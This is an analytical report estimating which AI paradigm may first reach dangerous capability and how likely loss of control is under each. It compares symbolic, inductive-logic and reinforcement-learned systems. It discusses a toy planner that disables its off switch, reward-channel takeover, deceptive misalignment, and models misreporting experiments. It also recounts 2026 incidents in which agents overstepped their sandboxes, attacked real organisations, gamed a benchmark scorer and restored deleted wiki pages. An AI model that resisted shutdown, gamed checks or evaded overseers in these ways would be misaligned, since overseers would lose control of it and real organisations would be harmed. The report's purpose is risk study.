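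Developers of language models have already adopted part of this programme. Reinforcement learning produced many of their models' recent gains in coding and mathematics, although it usually stops before release. If agents that keep learning succeed, they may well be language models with an extra stage of learning, which would put them in the same row of the table as current systems.

**Brain-like AGI.** Human brains invented language, science and technology without anyone to imitate. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks language models lack the learning algorithm that made this possible and owe much of their ability to copying what people wrote. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he suggests that the brain's algorithm may be fairly simple, and that once a version of it did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research.

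Nobody has demonstrated such an algorithm. But if Byrnes is right, there would be few visible results until shortly before dangerously capable systems arrive, so the lack of results counts less against his view than it would against the others. This also makes his view hard to test in advance, and the lack of results isn't evidence for it.

**Whole brain emulation.** Emulation is attractive because it does not require a theory of intelligence. If a computer reproduces how a brain works accurately enough, it should be able to do what the brain does. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation needs, including how connections change as the brain learns. Emulation is therefore very unlikely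 to be the first paradigm to produce dangerously capable systems within the next few years.

### The resource argument

When several approaches could work, the one with the most resources is likely to succeed first. Systems like the current ones have far more funding than any rival approach. Fortune described hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware in early 2025, mainly in the hope that such systems would become general AI.

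A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose two paradigms both work, and each one's chance of success in any year is proportional to the effort it receives. If one receives 19 times as much effort as the other, it arrives first 95% of the time. Even if each unit of effort on the neglected paradigm achieved five times as much, that paradigm would arrive first only about 21% of the time (5 / (19 + 5)).

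The model assumes that both paradigms work. If the larger one cannot reach the goal, its extra money does not help. If a small rival gets there first, the most likely reason is therefore that the leading paradigm stalled, so an estimator should spend more time on the probability of a stall than on comparing the merits of the rivals.

Forecasts based only on resources can miss a breakthrough by a small group. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet on two consumer graphics cards. It won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin over the hand-designed methods that most of the field used, and the field soon switched to neural networks. Byrnes's scenario, in which a small group finds a simple algorithm, would be a more extreme case.

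Resources can also move between paradigms. World models and experience-driven agents are neural networks, so they could use the same data centres and many of the same engineers as the leading paradigm. A symbolic program such as HAGeo, which runs on ordinary processors, would gain less from this hardware. A paradigm that resembles the leading one could therefore catch up faster than we would expect from its current budget, though the companies that lead today might be the ones to build it.

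Investment also depends partly on capability trends, because investors watch the same benchmarks as the estimator. An estimator who raises P(C) because progress is rapid, and then raises it again because investors noticed that progress, counts some of the evidence twice. Investment does give a separate reason to raise P(C), since it pays for more experiments and larger models.

### When current AI builds the next paradigm

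Current systems may help design whatever replaces them. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings at Anthropic strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

The second claim depends on a feedback loop in which better models do more research and the research produces better models. The loop could weaken if researchers run short of computing power for experiments, however many ideas they have. Davidson thinks a doubling in the pace of progress rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but that computing power could still become the limit later.

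A link between one paradigm and the next requires only the first claim. Suppose human researchers would take 30 years to find the missing ingredient for brain-like AGI, but it might take five if language models did most of the research. Rapid progress in the leading paradigm would then make a rival paradigm more likely to arrive by a given date, although the leading one might still become dangerous first.

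A model's faults could also affect any successor it designs. Sol and Fable 5 gave misleading accounts of their experiments on a small research problem. If a more capable model did the same while designing a new kind of AI, people might approve the design because of false results. A model with harmful aims could mislead people deliberately, or build a successor that shared those aims. The danger from the new paradigm would then depend partly on how far people could trust the models that designed it.

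The evidence for this argument is incomplete. Owen and Bye found that models could not yet match one human-invented technique, and a new paradigm would presumably be harder to invent. A system that could invent one without human help might already be dangerously capable, in which case the leading paradigm would have produced dangerous capabilities first. The argument is strongest if AI does much of the research but cannot yet undermine human control.

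The path in which current AI helps design brain-like AGI is worth recording separately. If brain-like AGI has a 2% chance of coming first, and current AI would do most of the design work in half of those cases, this path accounts for one percentage point of the 2%.

### Writing the estimate down

A usable estimate includes a deadline, the date it was made, and probabilities that add up to 100%, including the probability that no paradigm produces dangerously capable systems by the deadline. The example below, made in December 2026, gives the probability that each paradigm will be the first to produce such systems by the end of 2031. Its inputs are illustrative judgements, and readers can replace any of them.

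One can start by giving the leading approach, neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, a 60% chance of reaching the threshold by the deadline if no rival interferes. In 5% of those cases, a rival reaches the threshold first, in line with the resource argument. In the remaining 40% of cases, the leading approach falls short, and a rival has a 20% chance of succeeding in time.

- **Leading approach first:** 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%
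- **A rival first:** (0.60 × 0.05) + (0.40 × 0.20) = 11%
- **Nobody by the deadline:** 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%

The next step is to divide the rivals' 11% among them. Agents that learn mainly from experience get two percentage points. They share a row with the leading approach because both use neural networks and reinforcement learning.

| First to produce dangerously capable systems by the end of 2031 | Probability | What would raise it |
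|---|---|---|
| Neural networks trained by reinforcement | 59% | Models invent training techniques as good as those of human researchers |
| Neurosymbolic systems | 3% | A system with a built-in symbolic engine beats language models at open-ended work |
| Other machine learning, including world models | 2% | A world model carries out long tasks outside the laboratory |
| Brain-like AGI | 2% | A small system learns unfamiliar skills as quickly as a person |
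| Symbolic AI | 1% | Hand-written rules succeed well beyond mathematics and planning |
| Whole brain emulation | below 0.5% | Researchers emulate a working mouse brain |
| A paradigm not listed | 1% | An unfamiliar approach starts to match leading models |
| None by the deadline | 32% | Time horizons stop growing, or governments enforce a long pause |

Neurosymbolic systems have only 3% here, compared with an invented 35% in the earlier example, because language models that run code now count as neural networks. Under the broader definition, which counts those models as neurosymbolic, a large part of the 59% would move to the neurosymbolic row.

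The leading approach remains the most likely to reach the threshold first under a wide range of inputs. Suppose someone shares the AAAI respondents' doubts and gives it only a 20% chance of reaching the threshold by 2031. If the other inputs stay the same, it has a 19% chance of getting there first, compared with 17% for all its rivals combined. Someone who doubts the leading approach would rank a rival above it only if they were also confident that the rival would succeed soon.

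With a later deadline, the rivals can become more likely to succeed than the leading approach. If the same person still gives the leading approach a 20% chance by 2060 but thinks that rivals have a 70% chance of succeeding by then if it fails, the rivals' combined probability rises to 56%. The AAAI question had no deadline, so its respondents' answers are consistent with either view.

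## Comparing how symbolic, learned and reward-trained systems fail

The next factor in the expected-loss formula is P(L | C), the probability that people lose control of dangerously capable systems once they exist. Nobody can observe this directly for a whole paradigm, so researchers have to estimate it from how present systems fail and how easily people can find and fix the faults. Symbolic AI has a reputation for being safer on both counts because people can read its rules.

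*Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (Leech, Schoots and Skalse, 2020) is the fullest direct test of that reputation. It compares deep learning with inductive logic programming (ILP), in which a program learns logical rules from examples.

### Learned rules and learned weights

In inductive logic programming, the user supplies positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, and the program searches for rules that imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. *Inductive Logic Programming at Scale* (Cerna, 2026) illustrates this with a family tree. The background knowledge records who is whose mother or father, and the examples state that person *a* is a grandparent of *d* but not of *e*. From a few such facts, a program can learn that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y.

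Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a kind of machine learning, but its output looks like symbolic AI. This makes the comparison fairly clean, since both methods learn from examples and differ mainly in whether they produce rules or weights.

Leech and colleagues consider a system safe when people have specified its goals correctly, it acts on those goals robustly, and people have good grounds for believing both. For specification, ILP lets a user state two conditions exactly. Let B be the background knowledge, M the learned rules and E⁺ the positive examples, where ∧ means "and" and ⊭ means "does not imply".

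- **Weak consistency:** B ∧ M ⊭ False. The rules do not contradict the background knowledge.
- **Strong consistency:** B ∧ M ∧ E⁺ ⊭ False. There is still no contradiction after adding the positive examples.

A user can impose a requirement, such as "no machine is both halted and moving", by writing it in logic and adding it to B. A learner that enforces consistency then rejects any rules that conflict with it. In deep learning, developers usually add a penalty to the training objective instead, which discourages violations but does not rule them out.

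The guarantee has gaps, because ILP systems that tolerate noisy examples use those examples only as a guide, and probabilistic versions can violate even weak consistency. A larger problem is that people must write the requirement in logic. Leech and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this completely for human values, because people disagree about them and what is valuable depends on context. The requirement "do not undermine oversight" is probably just as hard to express in logic.

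Neither inductive logic programming (ILP) nor neural networks is clearly more robust. Renaming the terms in an ILP problem or repeating an example doesn't change the result, though in some systems reordering the examples can. But changing a single example from positive to negative can produce completely different rules. Neural networks usually tolerate small changes to their inputs, but an attacker can find tiny changes that cause errors.

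Inductive logic programming (ILP) gives its users more control than deep learning does over inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to choose among rules that fit the examples. Users can limit the length of the rules, list the concepts that may appear in them and supply templates. Strong assumptions also let ILP learn from very little data, often a single example, according to *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021). Deep learning developers choose the network's architecture, but they understand much less about why training produces one solution rather than another. This matters for loss of control because two networks with the same training score may behave differently in a situation that was not in their training data. However, an ILP user who constrains the search very tightly is close to writing the rules by hand, and may exclude the correct ones.

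Rules are also easier to repair. An engineer can delete a faulty rule or add a missing one without rerunning the learner. Retraining a network on new examples gives much less control over what else changes.

### Checking a property by resolution

Suppose an ILP program has learned two rules for a factory machine:

1. If the operator presses stop, the controller cuts the power.
2. If the controller cuts the power, the machine halts.

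An engineer wants to know whether these rules guarantee that the machine halts whenever the operator presses stop. The standard method, resolution, adds the opposite of the desired property to the rules and looks for a contradiction. Here, the engineer assumes that the operator presses stop and the machine does not halt. By rule 1, the controller cuts the power, so by rule 2, the machine halts. This contradicts the assumption, so the rules guarantee the property.

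Resolution is a stricter test than consistency. Without rule 2, the remaining rule would be consistent with the property but would not guarantee it.

Verification is computationally hard in the worst case for both logic programs and neural networks. Leech and colleagues argue that verification is often easy in practice for inductive logic programming (ILP), at least when the property can be written in Datalog, a restricted logical language. For neural networks, they reported that methods guaranteed to reach an answer could handle thousands of units, and methods that sometimes fail to could handle about 100,000.

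Neural network verification has improved since then. The best tools can now prove some properties of networks with millions of parameters, usually that no small change to a particular image will alter the network's label for it. They are still far from proving that a large language model will accept shutdown, which would require a much larger proof and a formal definition of accepting shutdown. Proving the same thing about a symbolic system would also require that definition.

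A proof also shows only that the rules are logically correct, not that the world matches them. If the stop button in the factory has a broken wire, the machine keeps moving even though the proof still holds.

### How readable the rules are

Leech and colleagues cite a study of 16 people in which access to a learned program let participants apply a concept they could not work out themselves. Participants did worse when the program was more complex.

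A larger experiment by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, had a similar result. They gave data about invented chemical reactions to 43 students who were familiar with logic programming. About half first tried to work out which chains of reactions release heat, and only one found the correct rules. The others in that group averaged 1.8 out of 7 on a test of the concept. After reading four rules that an ILP program had learned, they averaged 5.2.

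These results show that people can understand and use short learned programs, but not that they could oversee a powerful symbolic system with far more rules. Even short programs can be hard to read. In another experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, only 32 of 78 participants recognised that a program defined "ancestor", although this task came last and they may have been tired.

Rules that are easy to understand can still interact badly. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose automatic pricing systems drove the price of one book above $23 million. One system set its price slightly below the competitor's, while the other set its price about 27% above. Neither seller had considered how the two rules would interact.

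Neural networks have become less opaque since 2020. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic identified millions of features in one of its language models, each a pattern of activity linked to a concept. Strengthening the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model respond as if it were the bridge. A year later, they traced some of the steps a model took to reach its answers, and found that it selected rhyming words before writing the lines that led up to them. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

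Symbolic systems therefore still have an advantage, though a smaller one. A logic program is a complete description of its own behaviour, even if it is too long to read, while current explanations of neural networks are partial.

### Where the advantage runs out

Chin and colleagues describe the same contrast between the two paradigms in general. People can interpret a symbolic system's reasoning more directly, and its outputs are reliable within the domain its knowledge base covers. Machine learning systems are usually more opaque and less predictable.

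The restriction to a domain matters because a rule-based controller that follows its instructions exactly may still fail when something happens that its rules do not cover. Chin and colleagues warn that enforcing near-perfect alignment can remove the adaptability a system needs to handle disturbances.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is limited to narrow domains because it needs data that is already symbolic, such as a family tree or a list of reactions, and most data about the world is images, sound and ambiguous text. Many everyday concepts also seem to depend on degrees of similarity, which are hard to capture in rules. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) explains that a standard ILP program must fit every example, so a single wrong label can force it to learn a false rule or find none.

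By 2020 deep learning had also overtaken ILP in fields where ILP had once succeeded, including chemistry and the prediction of protein structure. Leech and colleagues point out that this may understate ILP's potential, because they found only about 130 ILP researchers worldwide, compared with about 420 people at one deep learning laboratory. More researchers might have closed some of the gap, but ILP would still need symbolic data.

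One remedy is a hybrid, in which a neural network turns raw data into facts and a symbolic program reasons about them. Researchers have used language and vision models to extract facts from incident reports and recordings of movement for an ILP program. However, such hybrids tend to lose the safety benefits of symbolic reasoning. If the network mistakes an operator pressing stop for an operator waving, the rules will lead to the wrong action even if someone has proved them correct. Papi (2026) notes that many neurosymbolic systems reason only about a network's outputs and treat the network itself as a black box.

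Whether a neurosymbolic system is safer than a neural network therefore depends on which decisions the symbolic part makes and whether that part can overrule the network. If the symbolic part only carries out calculations the network sends it, as when a language model runs code, being able to read it gives people little control over the network's goals.

### A planner that resists shutdown without learning

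People can lose control of an AI system even when they can see how it works. Suppose a planner uses a hand-written rule to score a short list of possible plans. Finishing its task earns 10 points, but there is a 20% chance that an operator will shut it down first, which earns 0. If it disables the off switch, it loses 1 point but is sure to finish. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected score of 8 and disabling it gives 9, so a planner that picks the plan with the highest expected score will disable the switch.

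| Plan | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone and do the task | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Disable the switch, then do the task | 10 − 1 | 9 |

The planner picks the second plan, disabling the switch, because the chance of shutdown lowers its score by 2 points on average (0.2 × 10), while disabling the switch lowers it by only 1. The planner has no neural network, has learned nothing and has no rule about survival. If disabling the switch deducted 3 points, the planner would leave it alone.

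Because the planner is symbolic, an engineer could see the problem in the scores before the planner acts. Suppose she subtracts 5 points from any plan that disables the switch. That plan now scores 4, so the planner no longer picks it. But her rule does not cover locking the operator out of the control room. If the planner could do that for 1.5 points, that plan would score 8.5 and the planner would pick it. In a planner with thousands of small actions, such as opening doors and sending messages, she might not recognise the plan that blocks the operator.

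The example is a small version of an argument in Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract these tendencies. Other authors call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals converge on the same intermediate steps. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his 2008 conference presentation, explicitly applies the argument to neural nets, theorem provers and production systems, which are programs made of if-then rules. His example of self-protection is a chess robot, which can't play chess if someone turns it off.

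The argument needs several assumptions:

- The system chooses actions by predicting their consequences and comparing them against a goal.
- Its model of the world includes its own shutdown and some way to prevent it.
- Shutdown would leave the goal less well achieved, and nothing in the goal gives enough weight to obeying the operator.
- Preventing shutdown is possible and costs less than it gains.

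Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) disputes the assumption about the system's model. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches, so more computing power would improve its moves but give it no reason to consider being unplugged. This is true of ordinary chess programs and the geometry program HAGeo, but the argument doesn't apply to a robot or software agent whose model includes people, switches and computers. An AI system would presumably need that kind of model to undermine human control.

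The assumption of a single, stable goal is also open to doubt. Omohundro thought that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and become more consistent, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines several possible weaknesses in this theory, including its fit with messy human motivation. People want to stay alive, but most do not pursue one goal at the expense of everything else, and a learned system might be similarly inconsistent. A hand-written planner that always picks the highest-scoring option fits Omohundro's theory better than many neural networks do.

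### Goals that nobody wrote

Anyone can read the toy planner's goal, but developers who train a neural network get behaviour without a readable statement of what goal, if any, the network has.

*Question 2*, an essay about how general AI might learn, describes two ways for goals to go wrong. In outer misalignment, a system achieves its goal in the wrong way. For example, a system told to raise the standard of living in poor countries might make a few people enormously rich, which raises the average. In inner misalignment, the system does the right thing for the wrong reason. It might introduce good economic policies to gain people's trust, then use that trust to take control.

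Symbolic planners are exposed to outer misalignment, as the engineer's incomplete penalty shows. A planner with a fixed, readable scoring rule is much less exposed to inner misalignment, because its developers know what it maximises. Learned systems can have both problems. Their greater exposure to inner misalignment is probably the most important safety difference between the techniques, because a system that behaves well to gain trust would look the same from outside as a safe one.

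It is less clear whether reinforcement learning is worse than learning from labelled examples. *Question 2* suggests that reinforcement learning may lead to more inner misalignment, because deception seems to require a system that represents what it values. It also suggests that labelled examples may lead to more outer misalignment, because a reward can specify more precisely which ways of reaching a goal are wrong. The second suggestion looks weak, because designers of reward functions often fail to anticipate the wrong ways of scoring well. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, rewarding it for points, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

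### Agents trained by reward over long periods

Some researchers think reinforcement learning deserves special treatment when it produces an agent with long-term plans. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that an advanced system whose objective is to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if they sometimes withhold that reward.

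Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy podcast. An agent's reward reaches it through some physical process, such as a person typing a score into a computer. An agent that forms hypotheses at least as well as people do would consider that controlling this process might bring high reward, and would test the idea if it had little to lose by doing so. If the test worked, the agent's best plan would be to take over the process and then prevent anyone from interfering. The chance of interference never falls to zero, so the agent would always have a reason to use more resources to reduce it.

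Cohen's conclusion applies only if the agent could carry out such a takeover and does not rule out the reward hypothesis from the start. He accepts that some agents would not meet these assumptions.

Cohen and colleagues extend the concern to all long-term planning agents, however developers build them. These systems are designed to choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. The toy planner suggests why the length of the period matters. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 0.2% each day and the task is still worth 10 points. On a one-day task, disabling the switch gains only 0.02 points, far less than the 1 point it loses. On a 100-day task, the chance of shutdown is about 18%, so disabling the switch gains 1.8 points, which is more than it loses. Disabling the switch becomes worthwhile at about 53 days.

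Testing may not reveal whether an AI system would escape human control. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), by Cohen and colleagues, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, explains that testers might have to give the system a real chance to escape to find out. They could simulate the opportunity instead, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the simulation and behave well until its release. The paper therefore proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and tightly control the resources needed to build them.

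A common reply is that reward need not become a trained system's goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A network trained this way might acquire other aims, or only a collection of habits. Cohen answers that agents that investigate with an open mind what produces reward should perform better in complicated environments, so more capable reinforcement learners should come closer to maximising it. Both positions are plausible, and experiments can partly settle the disagreement because it is about what training produces. Turner's point weakens the prediction that systems will seize their own reward channel, but it does less to rule out resistance to shutdown, because other long-term goals could also give a system reason to resist.

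In theory, a reinforcement learning agent can also lack the incentive. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent that eventually learns that changing the outside world cannot affect its reward. The paper proves that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, but the result about its incentives depends on a further assumption. In the interview, Cohen described a related design in which the agent works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward from the current session, which ends before the door opens. Such an agent would be inconvenient for many businesses because it could not interact quickly with the outside economy.

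In 2024 Cohen considered language models technically reinforcement learners, but thought that most of their ability came from imitating human text. He regards imitation as safer, because a good imitation of a person should be about as effective at pursuing any goal as that person. This is less reassuring now that reinforcement learning accounts for much of the improvement in coding and mathematics.

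The argument is stronger against long-horizon agents than against reinforcement learning as a technique. Cohen himself says that some long-term planning agents could be harmless or even excellent, but that nobody yet knows how to build them reliably. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously rather than by their training method.

### Why brain-like AGI might be harder to align

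Steven Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a particularly difficult kind of reinforcement learner. In his account, part of the brain builds a model of the world, another part evaluates possible thoughts and plans, and innate circuits supply the reward. An AGI built this way would learn continuously and choose plans because it expected them to lead to things it had come to value.

He thinks language models are easier to align because they copy behaviour directly, without first needing a motive for it. A model trained on text in which people answer politely or refuse to help with a crime learns to produce similar text. A brain-like system that observed the same people would learn what they do, but this would not make it act like them. It might use the knowledge to predict or manipulate them. How it behaved would depend almost entirely on its reward function.

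Byrnes argues that the obvious reward functions would fail. If developers reward an AI when it appears honest and penalise it when they catch it lying, the lesson that best fits those rewards is to avoid getting caught. Early in training, honesty may be the easiest way to do this, but a more capable system could find lies that nobody will detect. He therefore expects such systems to be ruthless unless researchers find a reward function with effects like those of human sympathy and the desire for approval.

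Continuous learning would add to the difficulty of making a system safe. *Question 2* observes that developers have to make one final state safe if a system stops learning at release, but have to consider all the ways it might develop if it keeps learning. The essay compares the second task to raising a child.

One reply is that humans have brain-like intelligence and most of them care about others. Byrnes agrees that this shows the problem has a solution. But people have innate social drives that nobody knows how to code, and some people seem to care much less about others than most do. Optimists can answer that those drives may be simple, and that a child's values come largely from experience. Developers might also use language models to examine a brain-like system's plans and reward it for its reasons as well as its visible behaviour. Whether this would work depends on how readable those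 plans are.

The contrast with language models is also shrinking as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because less of the models' behaviour then comes directly from human examples. Byrnes's argument gives a good reason to set P(L | C) higher for brain-like AGI than for a model trained mostly by imitation, but a weaker reason when the comparison is with a language model after extensive reinforcement learning. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so either estimate should have a wide range.

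Whole brain emulation would avoid part of the problem, because an accurate copy of a person's brain would have that person's social drives. A copied person could still object to being switched off, perhaps with stronger reasons than a chess robot would have.

### Technique, artefact and capability

The differences between these systems have several sources, and an estimator who attributes all of them to the paradigm will exaggerate the gap.

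| Difference | Main source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether developers know the system's goal | Technique | Programmers write a planner's goal, while training shapes a network's |
| Whether people can inspect and edit its behaviour | Technique | Rules are easier to read and change than weights |
| Whether it has an incentive to resist shutdown | Artefact | Any agent that plans around its own shutdown can have one |
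| How strong that incentive is | Artefact | A longer task leaves more time for an interruption |
| Whether it can act on the incentive or recognise a test | Capability | Both require a good model of the world and of people |
| Whether its rules are too numerous to read | Capability | Broader competence probably requires more rules |

These sources overlap. Developers use reinforcement learning, a technique, mainly to build agents, and training on long tasks can make an agent plan further ahead. If a technique usually leads to a more dangerous artefact, the estimate for its paradigm should reflect that.

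P(L | C) takes dangerous capability as given, so we should compare a symbolic planner with a neural agent that has similar abilities, access and task length. Both could have an incentive to resist shutdown, but developers would know the planner's goal and could check some of its properties by proof. This supports a lower P(L | C) for symbolic AI than for neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The estimate should not be near zero, because nobody knows how easy a symbolic system would be to understand if it were large enough to be dangerous. Neurosymbolic systems should get an estimate close to the one for neural networks unless the symbolic part makes the important decisions.

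## Reading incidents and tests as evidence

The case for giving symbolic AI a lower P(L | C) than neural networks trained by reinforcement learning rests mostly on how the two kinds of system work. We can partly check it against records of real failures and test results. AI agents caused dozens of documented incidents in 2026, and software with hand-written rules has caused expensive ones for much longer.

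### What learned agents did in 2026

Some of the best-documented cases come from cybersecurity tests, in which a developer asks a model to break into a practice target. In July 2026, after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked a real company, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three, and an alignment assessment it published in September adds a fourth. Each time, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

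| Model | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | The public repository's security system removed the package after about an hour |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took data from a real company and deleted records | The model recognised that the company was real but did not stop for that reason |
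| An internal research model | Broke into a real company's application | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems | The model had tried to abort its task and could not; Anthropic discovered the case about seven months later |

Nobody knew about these cases until the runs were over, so nobody had to regain control. The cases provide little evidence about whether people could have stopped a model that resisted. Anthropic found no sign that the models hid evidence or pursued any goal beyond the task.

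The research model's decision to stop is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same episode. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A database that recorded only the July account would misclassify these incidents.

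*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the largest incident, which the three investigated at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them began to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ran their own commands on its servers. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

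OpenAI's staff did not realise what had happened until Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By then the activity had fallen, largely because many of the agents' runs had ended. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that the agents had compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that this continued after July 13, the last day the investigators covered. OpenAI later deactivated the model mainly responsible, which its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype it never intended to release.

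An earlier case came closer to a contest over control. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a message board from May 24. When a moderator noticed in June and began deleting their pages, the agents put up backups. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI was apparently able to stop the agents after the moderator's deletions had failed.

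By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own, summarised in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. Another made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet in June, and OpenAI discovered it only in September.

Few of these reports include a dollar estimate of the damage, but nothing in them approaches $1.4 billion, the threshold between a deviation and bounded loss of control on the Playbook's severity scale.

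### Trading failures without learning

The programs at fault in two well-known trading failures followed fixed instructions and had no model of the wider world, so they were not AI in today's sense.

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers before the stock market opened on August 1, 2012. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new orders accidentally activated. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the company, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The company lost over $460 million.

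Knight's engineers could read every line of the program, but they did not fix the problem in time. Before trading began, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers fail too. A symbolic system may be easier to repair than a neural network when there is time to study it, but Knight had less than an hour.

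The flash crash of May 6, 2010 began with a program that followed its user's instructions. According to the joint report of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large investor used the program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor had set it to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other automated traders began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the same investor had taken more than five hours.

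Share indexes fell another 5–6% within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in the futures market then gave buyers time to return, and by about 3 p.m. most shares were trading near sensible prices again. The selling rule that started the feedback did not use a statistical model fitted to data, though some of the other traders' programs may have.

These failures show that software can do harm at great speed and scale without learning. The amount of harm also depends heavily on permissions. Knight's software could commit the company's money without approval, and its error cost more than any of the agent incidents above is known to have cost. Neither trading program looked for a way around obstacles, so switching it off or pausing the market was enough to stop the harm. The learned agents on the wiki, however, responded to deletions by making backups, which is much closer to the behaviour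 that could make a loss of control permanent.

### Failures per what?

Incident counts mean little without exposure, which is how many systems are in use, how many tasks they attempt and what they are permitted to do. Suppose agents from one paradigm fail 20 times in 10 million runs, and agents from another fail twice in 10,000. The first paradigm has ten times as many failures, but its failure rate is 2 per million runs, compared with 200 for the second.

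Anthropic's incidents illustrate how much the denominator matters. To look for further cases, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity, many of them unrelated to hacking. It also built a simulation in which, as in the Mythos 5 incident, the model could complete its task only by going beyond the systems it was meant to attack.

| What the rate is measured against | Result |
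|---|---|
| All 481 million transcripts | 7 harmful runs, or about 1 in 69 million |
| 141,006 test runs in which the model might have had internet access | 6 harmful runs, or about 1 in 23,500 |
| Simulated runs that recreate the Mythos 5 situation | Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% |

The second row has one run fewer because Anthropic found the fourth incident later, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

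All three rates can be correct because they measure different things. The first two describe how often harm occurred in a company's records, most of which gave the model no opportunity to attack a real organisation. The third estimates how one model behaves when it has that opportunity and no legitimate way to finish its task. P(L | C) depends on both opportunity and behaviour, so an estimator who used 1 in 69 million would be assuming that future systems will have as few opportunities as the model had in the average transcript.

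Exposure also differs greatly between paradigms. Almost all the agents that people trust with broad access in 2026 are built on neural networks. If 99% of agents used neural networks and every paradigm failed equally often, neural networks would account for 99% of the incidents.

The absence of incidents involving symbolic agents is equally uninformative. If a system has no failures in *n* independent runs, a standard rule of thumb is that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A system with no failures in 1,000 runs could therefore still have a failure rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million runs. Nobody has yet given a symbolic agent a comparable range of tasks and permissions, so *n* for the relevant kind of system is close to zero.

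The rule also requires independent runs, but many of these incidents share a cause. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, one for each misbehaving agent. Four of Anthropic's seven harmful runs were attempts at the same exercise against the same company. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta attributed a break-in by one of its models to the contractor involved in Anthropic's first three incidents, so these four incidents are partly evidence about one contractor.

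### Which failures become public

The published record depends heavily on who looks for failures and who discloses them. Of the 24 incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, all drawn from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models) and three come from an OpenAI blog post. A developer that publishes more detail will look worse in such a list than one that publishes nothing, so the difference does not mean that Anthropic's models cause seven times as many problems.

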